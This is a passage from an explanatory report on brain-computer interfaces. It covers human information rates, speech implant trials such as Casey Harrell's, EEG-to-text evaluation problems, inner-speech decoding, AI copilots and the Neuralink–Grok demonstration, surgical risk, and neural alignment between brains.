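For speech, Coupé and colleagues (2019) found a rate of about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. The rates are similar because speakers of faster languages pack less information into each syllable. Zheng and Meister consider 39 too high because the calculation leaves in much of the redundancy of language, a limitation Coupé's team acknowledged. Bergey and DeDeo, cited in *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025), count words instead of sounds and estimate about 13 bits per second. Zheng and Meister also get 13, based on the 160 words per minute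 that guidelines recommend for narrators.

Typing and speaking both need muscles, so Zheng and Meister also looked for tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, and one record holder inspected it for 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits per second. Memory may not be the limit here, because a champion who memorised a shuffled deck of cards took in about 18 bits per second, despite having to wait until five minutes after first seeing the deck to recall its order.

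The table collects these estimates with some others from Zheng and Meister's survey.

| Channel or activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Cones in one eye (capacity) | 1.6 billion |
| Retina to brain | about 10 million |
| Recognising an object (over half a second) | 30–50 |
| Speech, counted by sounds | 39 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 18 |
| Listening to English, counted by words | 13 |
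| Typing English | 10 |
| Pressing the key that matches a flashing lamp | 5 |

"Ten bits per second" therefore stands for a range of about 5 to 50 bits per second. This spread is small compared with the gap between the information rates of behaviour and the eye, but it matters when judging whether an implant could double a person's speed.

### Musk's bandwidth argument

In 2018 Musk described Neuralink's long-term purpose as making people "symbiotic with AI". He saw bandwidth as the obstacle: "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow." His argument works only if people have far more in their minds than they have time to type or say, and an implant can extract it. The extra information must also be useful to the AI, or sending it would not keep people involved in what the AI does.

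Musk has a point that typing is slow. According to The New York Times (2024), researchers in Finland analysed 136 million keystrokes from 168,000 volunteers and found an average speed of 51 words a minute, which is about 4 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's method. But someone typing at that speed could triple their rate by talking.

Zheng and Meister call the rest of the argument "the Musk illusion". They think people feel their inner life is much richer than anything they can express because they could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, and they mistake this for having them all at once, when the thoughts come one at a time. If the muscles were the bottleneck, speedcubers should inspect the cube much faster than they can turn it, yet competitors spend about equal time on each. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10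 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead.

Others who have looked at the evidence mostly accept the limit for tasks of this kind. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it". Even *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle's article published by the implant maker Paradromics, describes perception and behaviour as consistently remaining below 50 bits per second.

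The prediction about Musk remains unconfirmed. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that all existing estimates come from people acting through their natural bodies, so they cannot rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings. The speedcubing result makes such a stream less likely but doesn't rule it out, because we can observe the competitor's thoughts about the cube only through their hand movements. But Musk's argument requires the stream to exist, and a strong feeling of having more to say is poor evidence that it does.

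Comparing the fingers with the retina also exaggerates the imbalance between input and output. The retina sends information about a million times as fast as a typist does, but most of that information has nothing to do with communication. People read English at 28 to 45 bits per second and type it at 10, so the imbalance for language is only three- or fourfold.

Implants can still help people who cannot type or speak, but these people start well below the natural limit. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, participants moved a pointer at about 5 to 6 bits per second with a mouse and at 0.3 to 0.5 with Brainfingers, a noninvasive device. Implants have done better. By 2023, one had let a user produce 62 words a minute, about half the speed of a fast typist.

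### What ten bits per second leaves out

Sauerbrei and Pruszynski replied in a 2025 comment, *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second*. As Xie and Alanwar summarise it, the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski think that controlling movement occupies most neurons in the brain and spinal cord and accounts for most of the information a person handles. Sauerbrei gave The New York Times the examples of standing, walking and recovering from a stumble. But Sauerbrei called Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

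Zheng and Meister had considered a different objection about the unconscious, that people might absorb a great deal from sights they never consciously remember. They discuss kittens that researchers raised among vertical stripes. The kittens saw orientations within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and their visual cortex partly rewired itself to match. Even if it had adapted perfectly, the cortex would have gained only log<sub>2</sub>(180/40), or about 2 bits, of information. This is a good answer to the idea that the brain unconsciously stores everything it sees, but it does not address Sauerbrei's point, which is about controlling a body from moment to moment.

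Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* estimates the information rate of movement. If a body has 14 major joint groups, each can take 10 positions, and the brain updates them ten times a second, the rate is 14 × log<sub>2</sub>10 × 10, or about 465 bits per second. Paradromics makes high-data-rate implants, so it has an interest in a large number, and this one is an overestimate because joints move together and an elbow's current position is a good guide to its position a tenth of a second later. But the real figure could be several times smaller and still exceed 10 bits per second.

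The two sides are partly measuring different things. In Jiang's example, someone solving a Rubik's cube decides a few times a second which face to turn. Each turn also takes finger placement, grip, muscle coordination and corrections by touch, but these don't add to the task's information rate because they all serve the same decision. An interface would need to carry many of those details to control a robotic hand that replaced the solver's own, but not to tell a computer which face to turn.

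The replies therefore make a stronger case for medical implants than for Musk's position. Paradromics reasonably argues that telling a robot to throw a basketball loses most of what makes the game worth playing, even if the ball goes in. An implant that restores movement or sight may need hundreds or thousands of bits per second. But someone working with an AI has little reason to send it detailed movement data, such as the angle of their elbow.

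A better case for a faster implant is that it could pick up information a person isn't trying to express. Jiang compares a high-bandwidth interface to a "side-channel probe", which might detect attention, fatigue, a sense that something is wrong, or a word the user is preparing to speak. Some of this could help an AI a great deal. If the scientist who studies superconductors felt uneasy about one step in the machine's theory, the machine could explain that step again before she had found words for a question. But a brain also prepares words the person never chooses and actions the person cancels. If the machine is to treat a signal as her instruction, she has to recognise and confirm it, and confirming is a deliberate act, so the usual speed limit applies.

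### Spending ten bits per second on words

Suppose the scientist dictates to the machine by choosing one word at a time from a vocabulary of 125,000. If every word is equally likely, each choice takes log<sub>2</sub>125,000, or about 16.9 bits. At 10 bits per second, she needs about 1.7 seconds per word, or about 35 words a minute.

A language-model prior, a language model's estimate of which words are likely, reduces the number of bits she needs to choose each word. Choosing a word with probability *p* takes −log<sub>2</sub>*p* bits. After "Below this temperature the sample has no electrical", the model might give "resistance" a probability of one half, so she would need 1 bit to choose it. She would need 12 bits to choose a word with a probability of 1 in 4,096.

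Perplexity expresses the average cost as a number of options. For a text of *N* words it is

2<sup>−(1/*N*) Σ log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*w<sub>i</sub>* | earlier words)</sup>,

where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*th word. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 20 equally likely words. The average word then costs log<sub>2</sub>20, or about 4.3 bits, and the scientist produces about 139 words a minute.

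Most of the apparent fourfold gain from AI, from 35 to 139 words a minute, is not a gain over what people already do. Zheng and Meister's typist types 120 words a minute at 5 bits per word (1 bit per character and five characters per word), which corresponds to a perplexity of 32. The figure of 10 bits per second already takes the predictability of English into account. With the model, the scientist would be only about a sixth faster than the typist, even if the interface wasted nothing and the scientist never paused to check its suggestions.

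A strong prior can also make the decoder produce words she didn't intend. A decoder multiplies the prior odds of two words by how strongly the brain signal favours one over the other. If "resistance" has a probability of 1/2 and the word she wants has a probability of 1/4,096, the signal must favour her word by more than 2,048 to 1 for the decoder to choose it. When the recording is noisy, the decoder will tend to replace the unusual parts of what she means with something more ordinary, and those parts are often the ones that matter in a conversation about a new theory.

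Prediction could help much more with commands than with prose. If the machine knows a user's work well enough to narrow their next request to a thousand equally likely ones, the user can pick one with 10 bits, in about a second. If it can narrow the request to four equally likely ones, the user needs only 2 bits. Zheng and Meister make the similar point that a paralysed person whose robot anticipates their wishes could get a drink by saying "sip beer". An ordinary microphone can carry commands like these, so slow output is not much of a barrier to directing a machine that predicts its user well.

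If a machine can predict a supervisor's command with certainty, the command carries no information, and the machine would have acted the same way without her. Her control depends on being able to send commands it does not predict. These can still be short. If the machine assigns a probability of one in a thousand to her cancelling its plan, cancelling takes only about 10 bits. Deciding whether to cancel takes longer. Xie and Alanwar give a typical reading speed of 238 words a minute for nonfiction, so she would need about 75 seconds to read a 300-word plan, and understanding it could take far longer, as Bostrom's bottleneck argument implies. For a person supervising an AI, then, Musk is probably wrong to focus on speeding up communication from the brain to the machine rather than from the machine to the brain.

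### From a thousand neurons to a billion

Commands may need few bits, but Bostrom's translating interface would have to read from and write to perhaps billions of individual neurons. Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How Advances in Neural Recording Affect Data Analysis*, found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled roughly every seven years for about five decades. Going from a thousand neurons to a billion takes about 20 doublings, which would take about 140 years at that rate, or 40 years if the number doubled every two years.

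A thousand neurons is a fair starting point for implants in people. The device that Neuralink first put into a person, in January 2024, has 1,024 electrodes, though one electrode may pick up several neurons or none. Starting from the best animal research would shorten the estimate considerably. In 2021 researchers at Rockefeller University imaged about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex. Reaching a billion from there would take ten more doublings, or 70 years at the historical pace. However, the method required genetically modified mice and a window in the skull, and it sampled each neuron only about twice a second. The historical trend also combines quite different techniques, and the next one may not arrive in time to continue it.

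Tissue damage may prevent electrodes from recording anywhere near a billion neurons. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, a report on a meeting of 16 researchers and specialists, uses the term "butcher number" for the ratio of damaged cells to recorded cells, and calls current ratios unacceptably high for recording a whole brain. It gives no figures, but if the ratio were 10, recording a thousand neurons would damage 10,000 cells, which a brain of nearly a hundred billion neurons could probably spare. Recording a billion would damage 10 billion. Adding more electrodes of the same kind will therefore not be enough, because the damage per recorded neuron has to fall as the number of recorded neurons rises.

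The gentler methods in the workshop report also have limits. Light scatters in tissue, so optical recording cannot reach deep into the brain. Ultrasound goes deeper, but its resolution is normally about 100 microns, and a cube of visual cortex that wide contains roughly a hundred neurons. Researchers are working on both problems, and if they solve either one, the old doubling time will be a poor guide to future progress.

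Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, about the same rate as a person's entire behaviour. A thousand neurons could in principle carry 10,000 bits per second if each carried different information. Today's implants are slower because much of the activity is unrelated to what the user intends, and the relevant part is noisy and spread across many cells. Jiang therefore expects better recordings to keep improving accuracy even when the final message contains only tens of bits per second.

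Jiang also expects the gains to level off, and a simple model shows why. Suppose *n* electrodes all pick up the same intention, each with independent noise and a signal-to-noise ratio of *s*. Under standard assumptions about the noise, one reading from all of them carries ½ log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *ns*) bits. Once *ns* is large, doubling the number of electrodes adds about half a bit, whether from one thousand to two thousand or from half a billion to a billion. Electrodes that pick up different things can add much more information, but most of it will not be part of that intention.

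### Fast signals and meaningful ones

A bit rate measures how unpredictable a signal is, regardless of what the signal means. A screen of random static carries more information in this sense than a page of physics of the same size, because no pixel helps to predict the next one. The scientist would learn nothing from an implant that fed static into her visual cortex at 10 million bits per second, even though the channel would be extremely fast.

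A slow channel can also convey a great deal. Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an index into a codebook that speaker and listener share. The speaker sends only the index because the listener already has the content. The phrase "paired electrons" takes about a second to say. A physicist who hears it recalls an entire explanation of superconductivity, while a six-year-old learns almost nothing from the same signal. If the machine's theory uses concepts that the scientist has never acquired, she is in the child's position, and a faster connection would only deliver more signals that she cannot interpret.

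Forecasts of electrode counts cannot settle whether passing thoughts directly is AI-complete. Bostrom's translation argument already assumes adequate hardware, so even recording from a billion neurons would not answer the question.

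## Clinical trials and everyday use of implants that read the brain

Speech implants already turn brain activity into sentences, though nobody has built the interface Bostrom had in mind. Their designers have published enough detail to show which parts of the task require broad knowledge and which do not. The longest test so far involves a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced nearly two million words, at an average of 56 a minute. By Zheng and Meister's method, that speed is a little under 5 bits per second, or about half the rate of a fast typist. The Next Web's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* identifies him as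 Casey Harrell, who has returned to full-time work as an environmental advocate.

### From electrodes to a sentence

In July 2023 surgeons placed four small grids, with 256 electrodes in all, in the strip of Harrell's left cortex that controls the muscles of speech. When he tries to speak, the system works roughly as follows.

1. Each electrode measures a voltage 30,000 times a second. Software counts the spikes, i.e. the brief pulses that nearby neurons produce when they fire, and measures the strength of the signal in the same range of frequencies. This gives 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.
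2. A neural network converts these numbers into probabilities. Every 80 milliseconds it estimates how likely it is that Harrell is attempting each of the 39 phonemes, the distinct sounds of American English, or is silent.
3. A language model built from counts of short word sequences searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for sentences that fit both the phoneme probabilities and ordinary English.
4. When he stops, a large language model rescores the best candidates, and the winner appears on the screen. A synthetic voice that resembles his own before the illness can read it aloud.

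To train the network, the researchers show Harrell sentences and ask him to try to say them. They know which phonemes he attempted but not exactly when, because his speech is too slurred to measure. The training method gets around this by considering every possible timing. Let *a* be one way of spreading the right phonemes over the time steps, with blanks between them, and let *p<sub>t</sub>*(*a<sub>t</sub>*) be the probability that the network gives to the required output at step *t*. The probability of the whole phoneme sequence is then

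Σ<sub>*a*</sub> Π<sub>*t*</sub> *p<sub>t</sub>*(*a<sub>t</sub>*),

and training adjusts the network to raise this sum. Nothing in the procedure refers to what a sentence means. The network could learn from nonsense, provided that Harrell could try to pronounce it.

The language model would be needed even if the network never made a mistake. "The wire was bare" and "the wire was bear" consist of the same phonemes, so choosing between them requires knowledge of English.

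### The main speech trials

The first decoder to produce speech for a person with speech paralysis appeared in 2021 and had a vocabulary of 50 words, according to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts* (2024). Two teams reported much larger vocabularies in August 2023. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) reports a system that decoded 62 words a minute for a woman with ALS, from a vocabulary of 125,000, with 23.8% of the words wrong. *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control* (Metzger, Littlejohn and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for a woman who had been unable to speak since a stroke more than 18 years earlier. It used a sheet of 253 electrodes laid on the surface of her brain without piercing it, and reached 78 words a minute from a vocabulary of 1,024, with 25.5%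 of the words wrong. Her usual head-tracking device allowed about 14 words a minute.

Conversation is hard when a speech implant gets a quarter of the words wrong. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) reports reducing the error rate to 2.5% with Harrell, who had previously managed six or seven words a minute through a skilled interpreter or a head-controlled mouse. On the first day, the system reached 99.6% accuracy on a 50-word vocabulary with half an hour of training data. On the second day, it got 90.2% of words right from the full vocabulary.

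Extra electrodes explain only part of the improvement. Willett's team had estimated that doubling the number of electrodes multiplies the error rate by 0.57. Harrell had twice as many electrodes in the speech motor area as their participant, which would imply an error rate of about 14%. The rest of the improvement presumably came from better placement, training and language models, and perhaps from Harrell speaking only half as fast.

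The table gives results for prompted sentences, where the researchers knew what the participant was trying to say.

| Trial | Way of speaking | Vocabulary | Words a minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | Aloud | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| Metzger and colleagues, 2023 | Silently | 1,024 | 78 | 25.5% |
| Card and colleagues, 2024 | Aloud | 125,000 | 32 | 2.5% |
| Card and colleagues, 2026 | Aloud | 125,000 | 31 | under 1% |
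| Card and colleagues, 2026 | Silently | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% |

"Silently" here means that the participant tried to move his mouth without making a sound, which is different from imagining speech. Harrell switched to this method because it tired him less, and it also made him faster in daily life. The 99% accuracy and the rate of 56 words a minute therefore come from different conditions, although news reports tend to present them together.

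Everyday speech was also harder to decode than prompts. Harrell rated 53.3% of his 183,060 sentences as completely correct straight away. He corrected another 12.9% himself and rated 26.1% as mostly correct, which leaves about 8% that were wrong. He marked strictly, counting "cat" for "cats" as an error, and he often ran several sentences together, which makes a perfect result less likely. Even so, 53.3% is noticeably below the roughly two thirds expected for sentences averaging nearly 11 words if 3.5% of words were wrong and the errors were independent.

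Some newer systems produce sound directly. *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025) describes one that let Harrell hear a synthetic voice as he tried to speak, change its intonation, such as by raising the pitch at the end of a question, and sing short melodies. The delay was under 10 milliseconds, according to the review *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces*. In *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis*, participants controlled an avatar by attempting speech and gestures at the same time, using one implant on the surface of the brain.

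Electrodes in the speech area can also pick up signals for other movements. Harrell moves a computer cursor by imagining movements of his right hand, although he says he now does it by intuition. On a grid of small targets, he reached 2.9 bits per second with the implant and 0.8 with an eye tracker. With larger targets, the eye tracker was faster (2.6 against 1.7), and it requires no surgery.

### What the language model contributes

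The network that Willett and colleagues trained got 19.7% of phonemes wrong before a language model corrected its output. If those errors were independent, the network would get all of a three-phoneme word such as "heat" right only 52% of the time (0.803³). With the language model, the system got 76% of words right. By this rough calculation, the language model corrected about half of the words that contained errors.

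The 50-word test isolates the effect better. With the smaller vocabulary, the network made slightly more phoneme errors (21.4%), but the share of wrong words fell from 23.8% to 9.1%. The system had fewer words to confuse, even though the brain signal was no clearer. The team later ran the recordings from the 125,000-word test through a better language model, which reduced the share of wrong words to 17.4% without any new data from the brain.

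Metzger and colleagues also tested their network alone. It got 29.4% of speech sounds wrong, compared with 18.5% when combined with a vocabulary limit and a language model. They concluded that the network contributed most of the performance, and Willett's team similarly thought that good decoding was "not overly reliant on a language model". Both conclusions are reasonable for speech sounds but less reassuring for the words people need in conversation, since one wrong sound can spoil a word.

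In Mandarin, where each written character usually stands for one syllable, accuracy drops less without a language model. *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* reports that a decoder got 61.5% of characters right from brain activity alone and 73.1% with a simple language model. The language model slowed decoding from 57 characters a minute to 50.

Another comparison is Harrell's synthetic voice, which turns brain activity into sound without first choosing words. *A neural brain implant provides near instantaneous speech* reports that listeners got 43.75% of the words wrong when transcribing the voice, but always picked the right sentence from a list of six. This test still understates how much linguistic knowledge contributes, because the listeners knew English and could guess words they had not heard clearly, much as a language model does.

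A decoder with a strong language-model prior tends to make fluent mistakes. For example, Harrell rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as only mostly correct, and a stranger could not have told which part was wrong. Harrell could tell because he knew what he had tried to say and could see the screen. His ratings and corrections are therefore an important part of the system, and a person who could not give them would be much more exposed to the language model's guesses.

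### When noise scores as well as brain activity

The danger grows as the brain signal gets weaker. EEG sensors pick up a blurred mixture of brain activity through the skull, and the review *Advances in neuroprostheses* describes EEG-based language devices as still limited in speed and practicality. Several groups have used language models to reconstruct sentences from EEG recordings of people reading them, and some of the published scores looked impressive.

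*Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo et al., 2024) tested EEG-to-text models by giving them random noise in place of EEG, and found that they could score about as well on noise as on brain data. Many earlier evaluations had also given the model the correct preceding words at each step, a procedure called teacher forcing. A model that receives most of a sentence can often guess the next word without any recording. A model can also do fairly well by memorising the kinds of sentence in its training data.

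EEG may still contain information about language, but a score has little value until researchers subtract what the system could have achieved without the brain. A good test would compare real recordings with noise and with recordings from the wrong sentence, while the model generates every word itself.

The implant trials pass this kind of check. Metzger's team scrambled the timing of the brain data and found far more errors than with the real recordings. Harrell's use is persuasive for a different reason, because he told his family and colleagues things that no language model could have supplied. But a system may pass the comparison with noise on average and still invent a particular word, so the comparison can show that a brain contributed to the output, but not whether each word came from the user or the system.

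### Inner speech

The trials described so far require people to try to speak, which can be exhausting for someone with ALS. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) asked whether imagined words could be used instead. They compared neural activity during attempted speech, inner speech, listening and silent reading in four people with electrodes in motor cortex. The same word produced similar patterns in all four conditions, but the patterns were weaker when the person did not try to speak.

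Three of the four participants used a decoder for imagined sentences in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, it got between 14% and 33% of words wrong. With 125,000 words, which two of them tried, it got between 26% and 54% wrong. Decoding is thus much less accurate for inner speech than for attempted speech, though all three who used the decoder preferred inner speech because it took less effort.

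These results also raised a privacy concern, because a decoder trained only on attempted speech responded to inner speech at better than chance. An implant might in principle reveal words its user meant to keep private. The team found a separate component of the brain activity that reflected whether the person was trying to speak. When they trained a decoder to treat inner speech as silence, it stopped producing most of these words in tests on recorded data. They also tested a lock that opened only when the user imagined a certain keyword, and it responded correctly 98.75% of the time.

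Kunz and colleagues then looked for inner speech that participants had not been told to produce. Two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted. To rule out the language model as the source of this pattern, the team used one that contained only number words and ignored their usual order, a kind of precaution that the EEG studies lacked.

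The decoder did much worse when the team asked participants to think freely, for example about a favourite film quotation or food. It produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but the sentences were mostly gibberish. Kunz and colleagues chose not to publish them because they could not tell whether the occasional plausible phrase was related to what the person was thinking.

So inner-speech decoding can detect words that a person silently pronounces, and it may detect some that the person did not intend to share. It has not detected the thinking that comes before the words. A scientist who silently recited an equation might see parts of it on the screen, but her sense that the equation was wrong would not appear unless she put that into words too.

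### Why speech is easier to decode than abstract thought

One advantage of speech for engineers is that English words are all built from the same 39 phonemes, so a decoder that has learned them can produce words that were not in its training data. Nobody knows of a comparable set of units for ideas.

The brain signals are also conveniently close together. Willett and colleagues found signals for the jaw, larynx, lips and tongue within a square of cortex 3.2 millimetres wide. Consonants made with similar mouth movements tended to have similar patterns of brain activity, with a correlation of 0.61 between the two sets of similarities. The decoder was mostly reading instructions to muscles, which the brain still produced after years of paralysis. In Harrell's case, these signals also remained fairly stable for at least 19 months.

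By contrast, Willett's team found almost no useful information in area 44, part of a region that textbooks have long associated with producing language. A simple classifier identified sounds, words and mouth movements from activity there less than 12% of the time, while the same method identified words from a set of 50 with 94% accuracy using activity in the motor area. This suggests that decoding can become much harder when the signals come from an area even slightly further removed from muscle control. The experiment didn't test whether area 44 has a role in meaning.

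Perhaps the most important advantage of decoding speech is that researchers know what the decoder should produce. They can show Harrell a sentence and record his brain activity as he tries to say it. With a private idea, they would have to rely on the person's description of it in words. Each of these speech decoders also learned from the person who used it, so they provide little evidence about whether a decoder can transfer between people, let alone between a person and a machine.

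### Copilots and an imagined command to an AI

AI programs can infer not only what a person wants to say but also what they want to do. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, tested AI "copilots" with four people, one of them paralysed, who wore EEG caps to control a cursor and a robotic arm. The copilots inferred the user's goal from the weak brain signal and the situation. One helped move the cursor towards the target the user seemed to want. Another used a camera to locate blocks on a table and helped the arm pick up and place the one the user probably wanted.

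With the copilot, the paralysed participant hit targets at 3.9 times the previous rate. The participant also used the arm to move blocks to specified places, which had been impossible without the copilot. Harrell's system uses a much simpler version of the same idea, in which on-screen buttons gently attract the pointer that follows his gaze.

The copilot's help is useful because it has a short list of plausible goals, but that list also limits it. For example, someone who wanted to push a block off the table might have to steer against the copilot. The noise comparison applies here too, since a copilot that reached targets when given random signals would be choosing the targets itself.

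In autumn 2026, Neuralink combined a speech decoder with a far more general assistant. In September it released a video of a trial participant, Kenneth Shock, telling his partner that he loved her. The News International's *Elon Musk's Neuralink patient uses brain implant to say 'I Love You'* (2026) reports that he started the system, thought the phrase and confirmed it. The next demonstration, at the end of October, used Grok, an AI model from another of Elon Musk's companies. 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Shock imagined saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and Grok then took over the computer and opened YouTube. He also telephoned his wife for the first time in seven years, using a synthetic voice.

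The same report argues that the agent overcomes the implant's limited bandwidth, because one sentence replaces dozens of small cursor movements. That is true, and it could help Shock a lot, but a healthy user gets the same gain by speaking to Grok through a microphone. The implant supplied a short sentence, which Grok interpreted as it would any other, so connecting a brain to a general-purpose AI did not require the connection itself to be general.

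The demonstration does not show how often the system fails, since Neuralink chose what to include. After the September video, Myle noted in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that peer-reviewed data were still to come. Errors also matter more when an agent acts on the words. About a third of Harrell's everyday sentences contained mistakes that he left uncorrected. His family could ask what he meant, but an agent might delete the wrong file. A confirmation step like the one in September would prevent many such accidents but take extra time.

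### Implants in daily use by late 2026

Neuralink had implanted its device in at least 21 people by June 2026, all in research trials, and had no commercial approval, according to The Next Web. The first was Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. Vance's *The Merge* describes how a surgeon removed a circle of his skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex. The implant is about the size of a US quarter and sends its data wirelessly. Arbaugh wanted it to browse the web, send messages and play games without the mouth stick he had been using.

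Arbaugh's implant lets him move a cursor, and he reads an AI's output on a screen like everyone else. Vance's description of the device is therefore misleading when he writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain".

Arbaugh's implant also partly failed. Neuralink disclosed in May 2024 that some of the threads had pulled out of his brain in the weeks after surgery, leaving fewer working electrodes. Engineers restored his control by changing the decoding software. This is some evidence that software can compensate for lost electrodes, but it also shows that the number working on the day of surgery may not last.

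Other companies accept different compromises:

- Synchron threads a mesh tube with 16 electrodes through a vein in the neck until it lies in a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. This avoids opening the skull but gives a much cruder signal, suitable for selecting items on a screen. The company reported in 2024 that none of the six people in its US trial had died or become permanently more disabled because of the device within a year.
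- Precision Neuroscience makes a thin film with 1,024 electrodes that rests on the surface of the brain. In April 2025 US regulators cleared it for use for up to 30 days, so most people who have had one were already undergoing brain surgery for another reason.
- Paradromics makes a wireless implant with electrodes that enter the cortex. US regulators approved its first long-term trial in November 2025, with the aim of restoring speech.

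Paradromics advertises more than 200 bits per second for its device, which it says is 10 to 20 times the rate in clinical trials by Neuralink and BrainGate, the academic programme that includes Harrell's trial. The comparison favours Paradromics, whose figure comes from sheep that listened to tone sequences while the implant recorded from the hearing areas of their brains. That figure measures how well a decoder could identify the sounds, whereas Harrell's 5 bits per second measures what a person chose to say. The test does show that the hardware can carry a lot of information, which will be useful if people can supply that much.

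Some older implants have worked for months or years on simpler tasks. The review *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* describes a person with late-stage ALS who used one independently at home for around seven years, and a man who controlled computer applications with six spoken commands for three months without the decoder being recalibrated. China approved a commercial implant in 2026, the first of its kind according to The Next Web, so regular medical use has begun in at least one country.

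### Surgical risk and healthy volunteers

Harrell's operation took five hours, and surgeons had to open a five-centimetre-wide square of his skull. He went home on the third day and had no serious adverse events related to the study. Wires still pass through his skin to a rack of computers. Trained carers spend about 20 minutes connecting him each day, and he cannot take the system outside his home.

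The best evidence on risk comes from a longer record of similar implants. Rubin and colleagues (2023), in *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface System*, reviewed 14 people who had lived with the electrodes for a combined 12,203 days. They counted 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious. The most common was skin irritation around the connector. Nobody had an infection inside the skull, and no participant died or became permanently more disabled because of the implant.

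That is a good record for an experimental device, but 14 people are too few to rule out a rare, serious complication. If a complication affected one person in 20, a group of this size would have about an even chance of missing it. A man who can otherwise say only six words a minute may sensibly accept that uncertainty. A healthy person who speaks 150 words a minute would be taking a similar surgical risk for something slower and less accurate than their own speech.

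No company has publicly reported implanting a healthy person for enhancement, although some company leaders hope to offer this eventually. The nearest case is the neurologist Phil Kennedy, who paid surgeons in Belize to put electrodes in his own brain in 2014. Kennedy was healthy, but he wanted speech data for his research rather than greater intelligence. He temporarily lost the ability to speak after the operation. He recorded for a few weeks before doctors had to remove hardware because the wound had not closed. The average risk can't be estimated from one case, but his complications are a reason for caution about elective surgery.

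### How much general intelligence the decoders needed

The programs that read Harrell's brain can only convert his brain activity into movements or sounds. Based on its published layer sizes, the network that moves his cursor has fewer than 90,000 adjustable numbers, while large language models have many billions. His speech network is bigger, but the team trained it on a single consumer graphics card in 24 to 36 hours.

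The large language model that rescores his sentences has much broader knowledge and improves the output, but speech decoding has worked without one. In the 2023 trial by Willett and colleagues, the real-time system used a language model based only on three-word sequences, a technique that speech recognition had relied on for decades. The system got about three quarters of the words right from a vocabulary of 125,000.

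For speech, better recordings and better language models can partly replace each other. In the same trial, an improved language model cut the error rate by 27%, and doubling the number of electrodes would cut it by an estimated 43%. This fits the earlier suspicion that an interface needs general knowledge mainly to fill gaps in its recordings.

The result doesn't extend to thoughts without words, because Harrell's decoder never has to work out what he means or put anything into his brain. The review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* notes that current speech implants work in one direction and give the user no feedback through stimulation. A translating interface would need to interpret what the user means and send information into the brain, and these trials include neither ability.

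Bostrom's comparison of such an implant to a microphone with speech-recognition software has held up well. On prompted sentences, Harrell's implant is now at least as accurate as dictation software. Card and colleagues put the error rate of smartphone dictation at about 5%, twice that of Harrell's implant in 2024, although people dictating to a phone usually talk several times as fast.

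## Experiments in mapping one neural code onto another

Bostrom's translation argument depends on the claim that no simple rule can match the neurons of one brain with those of another in a way that transfers thoughts. Researchers can test part of this claim by recording two brains under the same conditions, fitting a rule to some of the recordings and checking whether it predicts the rest. Fairly simple rules work well for what people see and hear, and for how animals move. There is much less evidence that anyone could use such a rule to put a thought into a brain.

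### Rotating one brain's activity onto another's

The usual method, alignment, rotates two sets of recordings into a shared space. Suppose researchers measure activity at the same two places in a scientist's brain and her colleague's, relative to the average at each place. The scientist's readings are (2, 0) when she sees a face and (0, 1) when she sees a house. Her colleague's are (0, 2) for the face and (−1, 0) for the house. The readings don't match place by place, but a quarter turn anticlockwise, which takes every point (*x*, *y*) to (−*y*, *x*), moves both of the scientist's points onto her colleague's.

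Now she looks at a shoe, and her readings are (1, 1). The rule predicts (−1, 1) for the colleague. If the colleague's readings are (−0.9, 1.2), the prediction is off by about 0.2, while her own unrotated readings would have been off by about 1.9.

A rotation preserves the distance between every pair of points. The face and the house are √5, or about 2.2, apart in both brains, although the individual readings differ. With real data, researchers take readings at hundreds of places and search for the rotation *R*, with reflections allowed, that minimizes Σ‖*Rx<sub>i</sub>* − *y<sub>i</sub>*‖².

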